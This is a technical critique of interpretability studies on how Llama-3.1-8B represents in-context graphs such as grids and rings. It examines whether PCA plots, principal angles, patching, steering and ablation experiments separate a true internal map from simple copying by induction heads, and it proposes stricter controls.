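In the figure behind the orthogonality claim, the upper row of plots shows the class means with the grid's edges in blue, and the caption describes the lower row as the "same plots with red edges of ring overlaid". Both rows therefore show the same 16 points in the same two dimensions. A grid and a ring each need two dimensions, so if both are visible in one flat plot, they share a plane and do not lie in orthogonal subspaces.

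The grid might instead appear in components one and two and the ring in components three and four. That would match the wording of the claim better, but the right angle would then come from PCA, which always produces orthogonal components, and not from the model. Kowalyshyn and colleagues don't report angles between separately fitted subspaces. They list measuring angles to the graphs' Laplacian eigenvectors as a next step.

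They also do not report the normalised energy for either graph in the mixed prompts, which would show how well each set of lines fits the points. In their separate analysis of the ring, they conclude that the geometry and the behavioural transition "move together", but the energy did not fall as the context grew (it was 0.785 at short context and 0.828 ± 0.076 at 1,400 tokens).

The averaging could also have combined the two graphs. The class means come from a window at the end of the context, and the paper doesn't specify the window's length. If it were 50 tokens, as in Park and colleagues' work, the window at a context length of 1,400 tokens would fall entirely within the last segment, which comes from only one of the graphs. A class mean over several prompts would then average prompts that end on the grid with prompts that end on the ring. Both graphs could appear in the plot even if no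 single prompt had both in its hidden states.

### What copying would produce from two graphs

To test the argument against copying, we need to know what geometry copying would produce. At equal mixture, about half of a word's occurrences follow a grid neighbour and half follow a ring neighbour. The neighbour mixing proposed in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* then gives word $i$ the class mean

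$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{(average of its grid neighbours)} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{(average of its ring neighbours)}$$

This representation blends the two graphs by adding them, and a projection can often separate the terms of a sum. A representation can therefore be a blend and still contain two separable structures.

Two rings over the same 16 words show this exactly (own calculation). Number the words 0 to 15 around the first ring, and let the second ring link words that are five places apart, in the order 0, 5, 10, 15, 4 and so on. Mixing with both rings multiplies the variance of a wave with $k$ cycles around the first ring by

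$$\left(1 + \frac{\cos\theta_k + \cos 5\theta_k}{2}\right)^2, \qquad \theta_k = 22.5° \times k$$

Before mixing, every pair of waves from one to seven cycles has 13.3% of the variance. Afterwards, the order is as follows:

| Components | Cycles around the first ring | Variance multiplied by | Share of the pair | Shape in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2.73 | 34.2% | the second ring |
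| 3 and 4 | 1 | 1.61 | 20.2% | the first ring |
| 5 to 10 | 2, 4 and 6 | 1.00 | 12.5% each | neither ring |
| 11 and 12 | 7 | 0.53 | 6.7% | neither ring |
| 13 and 14 | 5 | 0.12 | 1.5% | neither ring |

The three-cycle wave produces the second ring because five places on the first ring correspond to 5 × 3 × 22.5 = 337.5 degrees, equivalent to one sixteenth of a turn backwards. This puts words that are neighbours on the second ring side by side.

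So a copier that has no information about either ring can produce two perfect rings, one in components 1 and 2 and the other in components 3 and 4. The two planes are also nearly orthogonal in activation space, because random word vectors with 4,096 coordinates are nearly perpendicular. Both rings have a normalised energy of 0.75, lower than either value Kowalyshyn and colleagues measured for their single ring.

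Some pairs of rings do not separate this neatly. If the second ring links words seven places apart, mixing the two rings' smoothest waves adds no variance, and the first two principal components show neither ring.

For a grid and a ring, the outcome depends on how the ring's order falls on the grid. Averaged over random orders, full-strength mixing has roughly these effects (own calculation, approximate):

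| Pattern over the 16 words | Variance before mixing | Variance after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| The ring's two smoothest patterns | 1 | 2.1 each |
| The grid's two smoothest patterns | 1 | 2.0 each |
| Average of all 15 non-constant patterns | 1 | 1.06 |

Both graphs' smooth patterns have about twice the average variance, so both should show up among the leading components. The graphs would seldom appear as cleanly as in the example with two rings. The ring's patterns usually overlap somewhat with the grid's, and its two-cycle waves have nearly as much variance, at 1.8 times the average, so a component may combine several patterns. A simulation with the actual arrangement of words could show what copying predicts for each plot. Without such a simulation, the presence of both graphs is not evidence against copying.

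### The days of the week

Before the mixture experiment, Park and colleagues reported two structures in different components of one PCA, one from the model's training and the other from the prompt. They arranged the seven days of the week on a ring in a new order, linking only days that are not adjacent in the calendar, and gave the model random pairs of neighbours from this ring. At layer 21, the first two components showed the ordinary weekly cycle, and the third and fourth showed the new ring.

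The model's predictions followed the calendar at first, but soon became less accurate by that standard. With more context, the model began to predict neighbours on the new ring. The calendar still accounted for more of the variance than the new ring did, even though the predictions no longer followed it. We therefore can't tell from the order of the components which structure determines the output.

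The right angle between the two rings again comes from PCA. But could the new ring also come from the calendar? If the similarity between days depends only on how far apart they are, the principal components are waves around the week, and with seven days there are only three pairs of them (own calculation):

| Wave | Days in order around the circle |
|---|---|
| One cycle per week | Mon, Tue, Wed, Thu, Fri, Sat, Sun |
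| Two cycles per week | Mon, Thu, Sun, Wed, Sat, Tue, Fri |
| Three cycles per week | Mon, Wed, Fri, Sun, Tue, Thu, Sat |

Slower waves usually have more variance, so the wave with two cycles would occupy components three and four. Plotting these components would give a ring in which neighbors are three days apart. If the prompt's new order matched this ring, the ring would appear in the same components where Park and colleagues found it, even if the prompt had no effect on the hidden states.

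They say the new links form a star when drawn on the weekly cycle, but they don't give the order in the text. The star could have a constant stride of two or three days, or it could be irregular. Only one of the 23 rings that link only non-adjacent days has a stride of three (own calculation), so a random choice would be unlikely to produce it. An irregular order such as Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Thursday, Tuesday, Saturday would rule out this explanation, because no single wave can produce it.

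Park and colleagues also measured the Dirichlet energy within components three and four, which fell as the context grew. A ring that came entirely from the calendar should be there from the beginning, so the drop suggests that the prompt contributes. A more direct check would be to project hidden states for the same days from ordinary text onto the two components and draw the new ring's links on them.

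Even if the new ring comes from the prompt, neighbour mixing could have produced it. The experiment shows that a structure from the prompt can coexist with a stronger one from training, but it doesn't show that the model deliberately keeps them apart.

### Principal angles and chordal distance

Two planes fitted separately need not be perpendicular, so the angle between them can be informative. Describing that relationship takes two angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between directions perpendicular to the pair that gave the first.

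We can calculate the principal angles between two planes by choosing two perpendicular vectors of length one in each plane and making them the columns of the matrices $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. In Llama-3.1-8B, each matrix has 4,096 rows. The singular values of the $2 \times 2$ matrix $Q_1^{\top}Q_2$ are the cosines of the principal angles, $\cos\theta_1$ and $\cos\theta_2$.

Two planes are orthogonal subspaces only if both of their principal angles are 90 degrees. The floor and a wall of a room are perpendicular in everyday language, but they are not orthogonal subspaces because they share the line where they meet. Their first principal angle is therefore 0 degrees, and only the second is 90. Two planes can be orthogonal only in a space with at least four dimensions.

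The chordal distance summarises both angles in one number:

$$d = \sqrt{\sin^2\theta_1 + \sin^2\theta_2}$$

The distance between two planes is 0 when they coincide and $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.414, when they are orthogonal. The floor and the wall have a distance of 1. Principal angles of 60 and 90 degrees give a distance of 1.32, so two planes can overlap considerably even when their distance looks close to the maximum.

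In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random planes are nearly orthogonal. In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/64, or 0.016, because each vector's length is spread over all the coordinates. For two random planes, the squared cosines of the principal angles sum to 4/4,096 on average. The angles are typically about 88 and 89.5 degrees, and the chordal distance rounds to 1.414 (own calculation).

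A measured distance of 1.41 therefore means that the two planes are no more similar than unrelated ones. It doesn't show that the model has any mechanism for separating them. However, a theory that predicts in advance which factors should be orthogonal can be tested against the hidden states, as discussed under "How strong is the evidence when the geometry is predicted in advance?".

The baseline is lower if the hidden states vary mainly in a few directions. The table gives the typical distance between random planes when the variation is spread evenly over different numbers of dimensions (own calculation).

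| Dimensions with variation | Typical chordal distance |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.414 |
| 100 | 1.400 |
| 50 | 1.386 |
| 15 | 1.317 |
| 10 | 1.265 |
| 5 | 1.095 |

If the hidden states varied in only ten dimensions, a distance of 1.41 would be larger than we would usually expect by chance. We need to know the spread of the hidden states as well as the number of coordinates to interpret a distance.

### Does the grid always occupy the same plane?

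In jackransome's experiment, the two planes came from separate prompts. The blog post compares the planes of the first two principal components across ten repeats of the 4×4 grid task under three conditions. The repeats use the same words in the same places, the same words in random places, or random words in random places.

The planes were very similar in the first condition and barely related in the third. In the second, they were barely aligned. jackransome had expected the second condition to look like the first, on the theory that the model builds the grid by modifying the words' own vectors. To explain the weak alignment, jackransome suggests neighbour mixing, which makes a word's hidden state depend on which words are its neighbours.

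The distances expected under neighbour mixing are easy to estimate. In the grid of Park and colleagues, one axis of the plane roughly contrasts the vectors for the words along one edge ("apple", "bird", "car" and "egg") with those for the words along the opposite edge ("rock", "math", "code" and "phone"). If the same words are rearranged, the axis contrasts different groups of them. Contrasts among 16 words form a 15-dimensional space, so two random placements should give planes about 1.32 apart. With entirely different words, the planes should be orthogonal, or about 1.41 apart.

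| What the repeats share | Distance expected from neighbour mixing (own calculation) | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Words and places | close to 0, apart from noise | very similar |
| Words only | about 1.32 | barely aligned |
| Neither | about 1.41 | barely related |

The estimate assumes that the words' vectors are perpendicular and equally long, which is only roughly true of real ones. It still explains why rearranging the same words leaves so little similarity.

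These results are evidence against the leading plane being a general map of grid positions, with fixed directions for "left" and "up", in which the model places whatever words the prompt contains. Such a map would have given similar planes in all three conditions. A shared map could still exist in directions with less variance, which the first two components would miss. The results also don't show that previous-token heads are the cause, because any process that builds the grid from the words' own vectors would produce the same dependence on where the words are placed.

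The first condition also shows that noise is not the main reason for the large distances in the other two. When jackransome ran another PCA on the 20 directions from the ten repeats with fixed words and places, three components explained 93.3% of the variation, so the ten planes lie almost entirely in one three-dimensional space.

The same estimate applies to the mixture experiment. A grid and a ring over the same 16 words arrange those words differently, so their planes should be roughly 1.3 apart even if the model only copies. Copying would therefore be enough to explain a nearly right angle between them.

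### How to test for orthogonality

The researcher should fit the two planes on separate data so that the angle between them can be informative. One plane would come from prompts that contain only the grid and the other from prompts that contain only the ring, with the same 16 words in both. The principal angles between these planes could then take any value.

In mixed prompts, the researcher can calculate separate class means for each type of segment. "Opera" would then have one average for grid segments and another for ring segments. If the model copies from the preceding word, the first set of averages should form a grid and the second a ring, because the preceding word always belongs to the current walk (except at the start of a segment). That result would therefore not be evidence against copying. Finding the ring in the grid segments too would be more interesting, since it would mean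 that the model maintains both graphs while reading only one.

Cross-projection, the obvious way to look for it, would show a ring even under pure copying. This method fits the ring's plane on the ring segments, then projects the class means from the grid segments onto that plane. The plane's axes are weighted sums of the words' own vectors, so each word's own vector already falls at its place on the ring. In the toy model, class means from a list of the same words in random order would form a perfect ring of about half the original size (own calculation). Class means from the grid segments would form a rougher ring, with a correlation of about 0.86 between their coordinates and the original ring's.

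The fix is to project hidden states for the same words from a prompt that never contained the ring, and use the result as the baseline. Only a ring larger or clearer than this baseline would come from the mixed context.

Noise makes separately fitted planes look more orthogonal than they are. If the estimated directions of a plane are half signal and half independent noise, measured by squared length, two estimates of the same plane will be about 60 degrees apart in both principal angles, with a chordal distance of 1.22 (own calculation). A distance of 1.3 between the grid and the ring would then be hardly larger than the distance between two estimates of the grid's plane. The right baseline is the similarity between two grid planes, each fitted to a different half of the grid prompts. This similarity is a ceiling, since two different structures can't be expected to match better than two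 measurements of the same structure.

For the chance level, the researcher can draw random planes that follow the covariance of the hidden states. The steps are:

1. Calculate the covariance matrix of the hidden states.
2. Draw two random vectors that are more likely to point where the hidden states vary more, and take the plane that contains them.
3. Draw a second plane in the same way and calculate the chordal distance between the two.
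4. Repeat this several thousand times, and compare the measured distance with the resulting distribution.

Researchers can make a stricter comparison by shuffling the words' places on the ring, finding the plane in activation space that best matches the shuffled ring, and measuring the angle between that plane and the grid's plane. If the real ring is no more orthogonal to the grid than the shuffled rings are, its angle to the grid reflects only that the two are different arrangements of the same words.

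### Following orthogonality through training

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) make a better case for two orthogonal subspaces, although in small transformers they trained themselves. In their simplest experiment, each sequence records the rolls of one loaded die, and the model predicts the next roll. Three dice produce 90% of the training sequences, and a larger set of other dice produces the rest. The other two experiments replace the dice with Markov chains (tables of transition probabilities between tokens) and with linear regression problems.

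A model can solve such a task by recognising one of the familiar dice and recalling its probabilities, or by estimating the probabilities from the rolls in the context. Only the second method works for an unfamiliar die. Yan and colleagues propose that the two methods use nearly orthogonal subspaces.

The researchers define the first subspace from the three familiar tasks. For each task, they average the hidden states over long contexts and subtract the overall average to get a "task vector". The three vectors add up to zero, so they span a plane. The researchers then give the model unfamiliar tasks and measure how much of the squared length of its averaged hidden states lies in this plane. The plane and these hidden states come from different data, so the method doesn't force them to be orthogonal.

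The share starts high in all the models. It stays high in those trained on few different tasks and falls close to zero in those trained on many. Yan and colleagues warn that a low share is weak evidence on its own, because a random subspace in a high-dimensional space is nearly orthogonal to any small one. In the dice experiment, each hidden state has 128 numbers, so a plane would contain about 1.6% of a random vector's squared length (own calculation).

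They therefore compare the subspace that matters for unfamiliar tasks with random subspaces. The subspace for unfamiliar tasks begins inside the task-vector plane, and its overlap with the plane falls to chance level as the model learns to handle those tasks. This change is more informative than the final angle, because if high dimension alone explained the near-orthogonality, the two subspaces should have been nearly orthogonal from the start.

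Yan and colleagues also suppress each subspace and measure how much worse the model performs. In the table, 100% means the model loses everything it gained from reading the context, and higher values mean it does worse than it would without the context.

| Experiment | Suppress task-vector subspace: familiar tasks | Suppress task-vector subspace: unfamiliar tasks | Suppress second subspace: familiar tasks | Suppress second subspace: unfamiliar tasks |
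|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% |
| Markov chains | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% |
| Linear regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% |

Random subspaces the same size as the second one had effects of only 1.9% to 3.0%. So each subspace is needed for one kind of task and matters little for the other. A plot of principal components can't show this.

However, the researchers searched for the second subspace only among directions perpendicular to the first, so those two are orthogonal by construction. The independent evidence for separation is that hidden states for unfamiliar tasks move out of the task-vector plane during training, and that suppressing this plane does little damage to those tasks. The separation breaks down in the last layers, where Yan and colleagues think a signal shared by both kinds of prediction dominates.

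They looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The familiar tasks were word functions such as translating from English to French, and the unfamiliar ones applied an unnatural transformation to the input word or the answer. Hidden states for the unfamiliar tasks again stayed nearly orthogonal to the task-vector subspace. They did not suppress either subspace in these models, and they describe this evidence as observational.

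## Does the model use the geometry to make its predictions?

A plot of class means can't show what later layers do with the hidden states. If every later layer multiplied a word's coordinates on the ring by zero, the ring would still be obvious in the plot but wouldn't affect the predictions.

An intervention changes the hidden state but not the prompt, so any change in the output must come from the change in the hidden state. In graph tracing, researchers have replaced hidden states with others (activation patching), added fixed vectors to them (steering) and removed subspaces from them (ablation). All of these changed the model's predictions, so the directions that show the grid or the ring influence the output. But none of the experiments shows that the model uses these directions to determine a word's position in the grid or ring.

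The main alternative explanation is that induction heads make the predictions by copying what followed earlier occurrences of the current word. An intervention that changes which word these heads match, or the result they have already stored, will also change the predictions, even if the model has no map.

### Moving a word to another place

Park and colleagues tried to move a word on the graph by changing its hidden state along the principal components. Suppose the walk has reached "opera" and the target is "apple". They averaged the hidden states for "apple" over the last 200 tokens, then gave the state for "opera" the same coordinates as this average along the first two or three components, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. If these components determine the position from which the model predicts the next word, it should now predict "house" or "bird", the neighbours of "apple".

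They did this in 1,000 random contexts, moving the last word to every other place on the graph. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target, how often its top three included one, and the total probability it gave to the target's neighbours.

| Graph | Intervention | Top prediction | In the top three | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Two components | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
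| Ring | Three components | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Ring | None | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Ring | Random vector | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Grid | Two components | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Grid | Three components | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Grid | None | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Grid | Random vector | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

The scores without an intervention are above zero because the current word and the target sometimes share a neighbour. On the honeycomb, the top prediction was right in 30% of cases with two components and 42% with three, compared with 7% without an intervention.

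Changing two of 4,096 coordinates redirects the top prediction in more than half of cases on the grid and the ring. This is good evidence that the leading components affect the output. Park and colleagues call the method rudimentary and conclude only that the components have some causal role.

The results suggest that the model also uses information that the plot doesn't show. A circle needs only two dimensions, so the gain from a third component on the ring probably comes from information other than position on the circle. Top-three accuracy is also much higher than top-one accuracy. We would expect this if the two components give only a rough location, because the words closest to the target's location are the target itself and its neighbours, and the model needs other information to rule out the target.

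### What a lookup would do after the same change

The toy model of neighbour mixing shows how this intervention could work without a map. In the ring of ten words, each word's hidden state is its own vector plus half of each neighbour's vector. An attention head in a later layer compares this state with all ten word vectors to identify the current word. The table shows how well each word matches (own calculation).

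| Steps from the current word | Unchanged state | Moved to the opposite word | Ring's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.09 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 5 (opposite) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Moving the state along only two components makes the opposite word the best match. The head would then attend to earlier occurrences of that word and copy what followed them, so the model would predict the opposite word's neighbours. The two components affect the output because they help identify the current word, and nothing in this toy model uses position on the ring.

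In a late layer, the leading components may instead reflect the prediction, because the average position of the predicted neighbours is close to the current word's position. Park and colleagues don't say which layer they changed, so either explanation could apply.

### Removing the grid

jackransome removed the geometry instead of changing it. This work appeared in 2026 on a personal blog and has not been peer reviewed. The removed subspace is the three-dimensional one that contains nearly all of the grid planes from the ten repeats with fixed words and places. The test used ten prompts of 1,500 tokens, with the same words in the same places, and averaged rule-following accuracy over all positions.

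| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| Random three-dimensional subspace | 89.7% |
| Grid's subspace | 69.5% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 28% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads and grid's subspace | 20% |

The head ablations follow those in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, which treats the grid as a by-product of copying. jackransome disagrees because removing the grid reduces accuracy by 20 percentage points, which should not happen if the grid were only a by-product.

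jackransome also removed only the top two previous-token heads, with and without the subspace, and found that the losses seemed to add up. This suggests that other parts of the model also write to the subspace, and that the two heads contribute to accuracy in some other way as well. jackransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help with the task, but not all of it.

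The results with 32 heads removed fit this conclusion less well. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 20%, slightly above jackransome's chance level of 18.8%. Removing the subspace leaves the intact model with 71% of its advantage over guessing (own calculation), but leaves almost none once the 32 heads are gone. If the subspace only carried what these heads copy, removing it should matter less without them. The subspace may therefore contain something else the model needs, although small differences so close to chance are hard to interpret.

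Removing the grid's subspace may lower accuracy by making the current word harder to identify. The subspace consists of the directions that best distinguish the 16 words, so removing it makes the words more alike. In the last column of the toy model's table, the current word's match falls from 1.00 to 0.64, and the opposite word's rises from 0 to 0.36. The current word is still the best match, but a head that divides its attention according to these values would copy more from the wrong places, which would lower accuracy even if the model never used the grid's geometry.

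### Why a random subspace is a weak control

Removing the random subspace barely changes the hidden states, because three random directions in 4,096 dimensions contain on average 3/4,096 of the variance, or 0.07%, however the variance is distributed (own calculation). The leading components contain a large share of the differences between the words. The comparison therefore shows that removing a subspace does no harm in itself, but it doesn't show that the grid matters more than other differences between words. The same objection applies to the random vector in Park and colleagues' experiment.

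A better control would remove as much of the class means' variance as removing the first three components does. The control subspace needs more than three dimensions, because the first three components contain more of this variance than any other three directions. For example, in the toy model of a 16-word ring after one round of mixing, the first two components hold 37% of the variance and the next three hold 39% (own calculation). If removing the next three harmed the predictions as much as removing the first two, the ring would have no special importance for the predictions.

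*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, which studies a different task, matches the size of the change instead. Its random subspace has the same number of dimensions as the graph's, and the intervention moves each word's hidden state the same distance in both. This is a much better control than an unscaled random subspace, although later layers may still hardly use most random directions.

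The same paper also sets the coordinates in the removed subspace to their average over all the words rather than to zero. Setting them to zero would also delete whatever the words have in common in that subspace, which could disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the graph.

### Replacing the last hidden state

The patching experiment by Kowalyshyn and colleagues controls for word identity. Each of their 200 prompt pairs has a walk over a grid and a walk over a ring, both 1,400 tokens long and ending at the same word. While the model processes the ring prompt, they replace its hidden state at the last position with the one from the grid prompt. The current word stays the same, so any change in the prediction must come from something else in the state.

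They measure the model's preference as the average score (logit) of the last word's grid neighbours minus the average score of its ring neighbours. If $\Delta$ is this difference, the effect of the patch is

$$E = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{ring}}}{\Delta_{\text{grid}} - \Delta_{\text{ring}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the model's predictions still favor the ring as much as before, and an effect of 1 means they favor the grid as much as they do in the grid prompt.

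| Layer | Effect of the patch | Preference for "held-out" grid neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.81 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.00 |

Kowalyshyn and colleagues correctly conclude that late hidden states control the model's preference between the graphs, but the same would be true for almost any task. The model calculates its prediction from the last position's final hidden state, so replacing that state after the last layer must give an effect of exactly 1. At most two layers remain after layer 30, so an effect of 0.987 there is not surprising.

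The value at layer 16 is more informative because it shows that more than half of the preference is determined halfway through the model. A lookup could also produce this result. If induction heads have found the grid neighbours by layer 16, the hidden state contains them and the patch transfers them.

The experiment also doesn't test the geometry in the PCA plots, because it replaces all 4,096 numbers, including the prediction itself and everything else that differs between the two prompts. Testing the plane in which the grid appears would require replacing only the coordinates in that plane and comparing the effect with that of the full patch.

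### The "held-out" edges

Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to rule out copying by separately examining "held-out" edges, which are grid edges at the last word that never appeared in the ring prompt. By layer 26, the patched model scored the words at the other end of these edges higher than the ring neighbours. A model that relied only on steps seen in the ring prompt could not do this.

But the patched hidden state comes from the grid prompt, where the "held-out" edges did appear. A walk of 1,400 tokens crosses each of the grid's 24 edges about 58 times on average (own calculation). The model could have copied these steps while reading the grid prompt, and the patch would then transfer the result. The "held-out" edges are the grid edges that are not in the ring, because a ring walk of this length almost certainly crosses every ring edge.

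They also observe that the effect on these edges becomes positive only in the late layers, and take this delay as a sign that local transitions still matter. The delay seems to come from comparing two different scales. The main effect is a fraction that starts at 0, whereas the preference for held-out neighbours is a raw difference in scores that starts far below 0. A straight line through the values at layers 16 and 30 predicts a preference of 0.43 at layer 26, and the measured value is 0.49 (own calculation). So the held-out neighbours appear to follow the main effect closely at these three layers, with no separate delay.

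### Steering from the ring to the grid

For the steering experiment, Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged the last hidden state over 1,000 grid prompts and over 1,000 ring prompts, and subtracted the ring average from the grid average. They multiplied this difference by a strength $\alpha$ and added it to the last hidden state of new ring prompts. The table gives the averages over layers 20 to 28 and 500 pairs of prompts, on the same scale as the effect of the patch.

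| Strength | Grid minus ring | Random vector of equal length | Vector from shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.192 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.003 | −0.003 |
| 5 | 0.449 | 0.019 | −0.006 |

The vector clearly has an effect that a random vector of the same length does not, and reversing its sign reverses the effect. However, at a strength of 1, which corresponds to the actual average difference between grid and ring states, the vector moves the model only about 9% of the distance between the two preferences. The headline value of 0.449 requires a change five times as large, which may produce hidden states that never occur naturally.

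It is also unclear how the vector could give the model information about the grid. The ring prompt contains no grid walk, so the model can't find the current word's grid neighbours there. The vector is the same whichever word comes last, and averaging over many last words removes most of what is specific to any one of them, so the vector can hardly encode that "opera" is next to "egg", "plane" and "mango".

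An effect of 0.449 is possible even if the model learns nothing about the grid. If steering only erased the preference for ring neighbours, $\Delta$ would become zero. The effect would then be 0.5, provided that the model's original preferences for the two graphs were equally strong. Such erasure would also explain why Kowalyshyn and colleagues found it hard to raise the scores of specific held-out neighbours by steering.

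The vector may represent confidence. Most words have fewer neighbours on the ring than on the grid, so the model can concentrate its probability on fewer words for ring prompts. Adding the vector would then make its predictions less concentrated, and subtracting it would make them more concentrated, which fits the signs in the table. Steering grid prompts towards the ring had a weaker effect. A pure confidence signal should have strengthened the preference for the grid in that case, so confidence is probably not the whole explanation.

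The control with shuffled labels is weaker than it looks because its vector may have been too short to have much effect in any direction. Kowalyshyn and colleagues matched the random vector's length to the real vector's, but they don't report doing the same for the shuffled one. If they didn't, the shuffled vector would be only about 4.5% as long as a single state's typical distance from the mean, because it is the difference between two averages of 1,000 states each, drawn from the same mixture (own calculation).

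### The subspace-patching illusion

Replacing only part of a hidden state avoids some of these problems, but changing a subspace can alter the output as expected even when the model doesn't normally use that subspace for the purpose. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion.

Take two prompts, A and B, whose hidden states in some part of the model are $h_A$ and $h_B$. To patch from A into B along a direction $v$ of length one, the researcher replaces only the coordinate along $v$:

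$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^{\top}h_A - v^{\top}h_B)\,v$$

The illusion needs two perpendicular directions. The two prompts' hidden states differ along the "disconnected" direction, which later layers don't use. Changing the hidden state along the other, "dormant" direction could change the output, but both prompts have the same value there. Suppose the hidden states are (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B, and the output is the second number, so it is 0 for both prompts.

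Next, we patch along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The coordinates along $v$ are 0.71 for A and −0.71 for B. Raising B's coordinate to A's value adds (1, 1) to the state, which becomes (0, 1), so the output changes from 0 to 1. The prompts differ only in the first number, which the model ignores, but the patch uses that difference to change the second number, which is the same for both prompts. This makes the diagonal seem to carry the difference between the prompts to the output, even though it does not.

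Replacing the whole state would reveal the mistake, because the output stays at 0 when B receives the complete state (1, 0). We should therefore be suspicious whenever patching part of a state has a larger effect than patching all of it.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model that had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. They used gradient descent to search for a direction with the desired effect on the model's output, and found one inside an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. An MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. It computes more numbers internally than it passes on, so many directions inside it cannot affect its output. The same search also found a direction that the model did use, which the researchers confirmed by tracing how other parts of the model wrote and read it.

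Another possible explanation for such cases is that the model uses two directions whose effects normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely as a general explanation, because nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of the model would have to contain such a pair. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

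The illusion is probably not the main problem for graph tracing. Makelov and colleagues argue that patching is less prone to it in the residual stream, which is where the graph tracing experiments intervene. PCA also chooses directions by their variance, not their effect on the output, so nobody searched for a direction that would give the desired result. But a principal component can still combine a high-variance direction that has little effect on later layers with a low-variance direction that affects them more. Moving a word's hidden state along this component could then push it outside its normal range in the low-variance direction. Comparing Park and colleagues' intervention with a full replacement by the target's average state would help check this.

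### Steering along a curved surface

Adding a vector moves a hidden state in a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that steering should instead follow the curved surface where natural hidden states lie. They tested this on a 5×5 grid and a cylinder with 81 words, again in Llama-3.1-8B, using walks of 2,048 tokens that never return immediately to the previous word.

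For each word, they averaged the last position's hidden states at layer 28 and kept the first 64 principal components. They then fitted a smooth surface through the averages, using each word's true place on the grid as its coordinates. To steer from one word to another, they replaced the last hidden state with each of 50 successive points on the way and averaged the predictions over five prompts.

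When the researchers steered along the surface, the predictions moved through the places in between, and they could change a word's row without changing its column, and vice versa. When they steered along a straight line, the probability jumped from one end to the other, which they call "teleportation". *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast for predictions with different target distributions, where steering in a straight line moved the output much further from the intended distribution.

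Wurgaft and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the geometry shapes the model's behaviour. But their method partly guarantees the result on the grid, because the surface passes exactly through the average state of every word, in the true order. The path from "bird" to "sand", for example, would go through the average state for "milk". Giving the model that state near its last layers should make it predict the neighbours of "milk", whether it uses a map or a lookup.

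The comparison with straight lines is not entirely fair either. Steering along the surface changes only the 64 components and leaves the rest of the prompt's hidden state unchanged, whereas steering in a straight line replaces the whole state with a mixture of two averages, which also deletes everything specific to the prompt. This may explain some of the difference between the methods. A fair test would restrict both to the same 64 components.

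Wurgaft and colleagues also compare distances along the surface of hidden states with distances along a similar surface fitted to the model's output probabilities, and find a correlation of 0.99. When they use straight-line distances between the hidden states instead, the correlation is 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. They take the 0.99 correlation as a sign that both surfaces have nearly the same geometry.

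But fitting both surfaces with the same true coordinates could produce a high correlation by itself. For example, five points that are all equally far from one another have no order. If straight lines connect them in a fixed sequence, the third point is twice as far from the first along the lines as the second is, the fourth is three times as far, and so on. Any other five equidistant points connected in the same sequence give the same proportions, so the two sets of distances have a correlation of 1 (own calculation). The correlation of 0.90 for straight-line distances is better evidence about the hidden states, because those distances do not depend on a fitted path between the words.

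To check how much the fitting contributes to the smoothness, the researchers could assign the words to random places on the grid and fit a surface to the same averages. If steering along this surface moved the predictions just as smoothly through the shuffled order, the smoothness would be weak evidence about the grid. If the predictions between the words became erratic, the true arrangement would matter.

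The choice of layer also limits the conclusion. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer to ensure that the model had finished computing the geometry, and they acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the output directly. Testing whether the model uses the grid as an intermediate step towards its prediction would require interventions in earlier layers.

### Telling a map from a lookup

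A prompt without a graph could show whether removing the grid lowers accuracy because it erases the current word. The researcher would put the 16 words in a random order, repeat the list many times, and have the model predict the next word. The model would still have to identify the current word and look up what followed it, but it would have no grid to use. The researcher could remove the same subspace here because it is made largely from the words' own vectors. If accuracy fell as much as in graph tracing, the loss would come from disrupting the lookup. If it hardly fell, jackransome's interpretation would become much more convincing.

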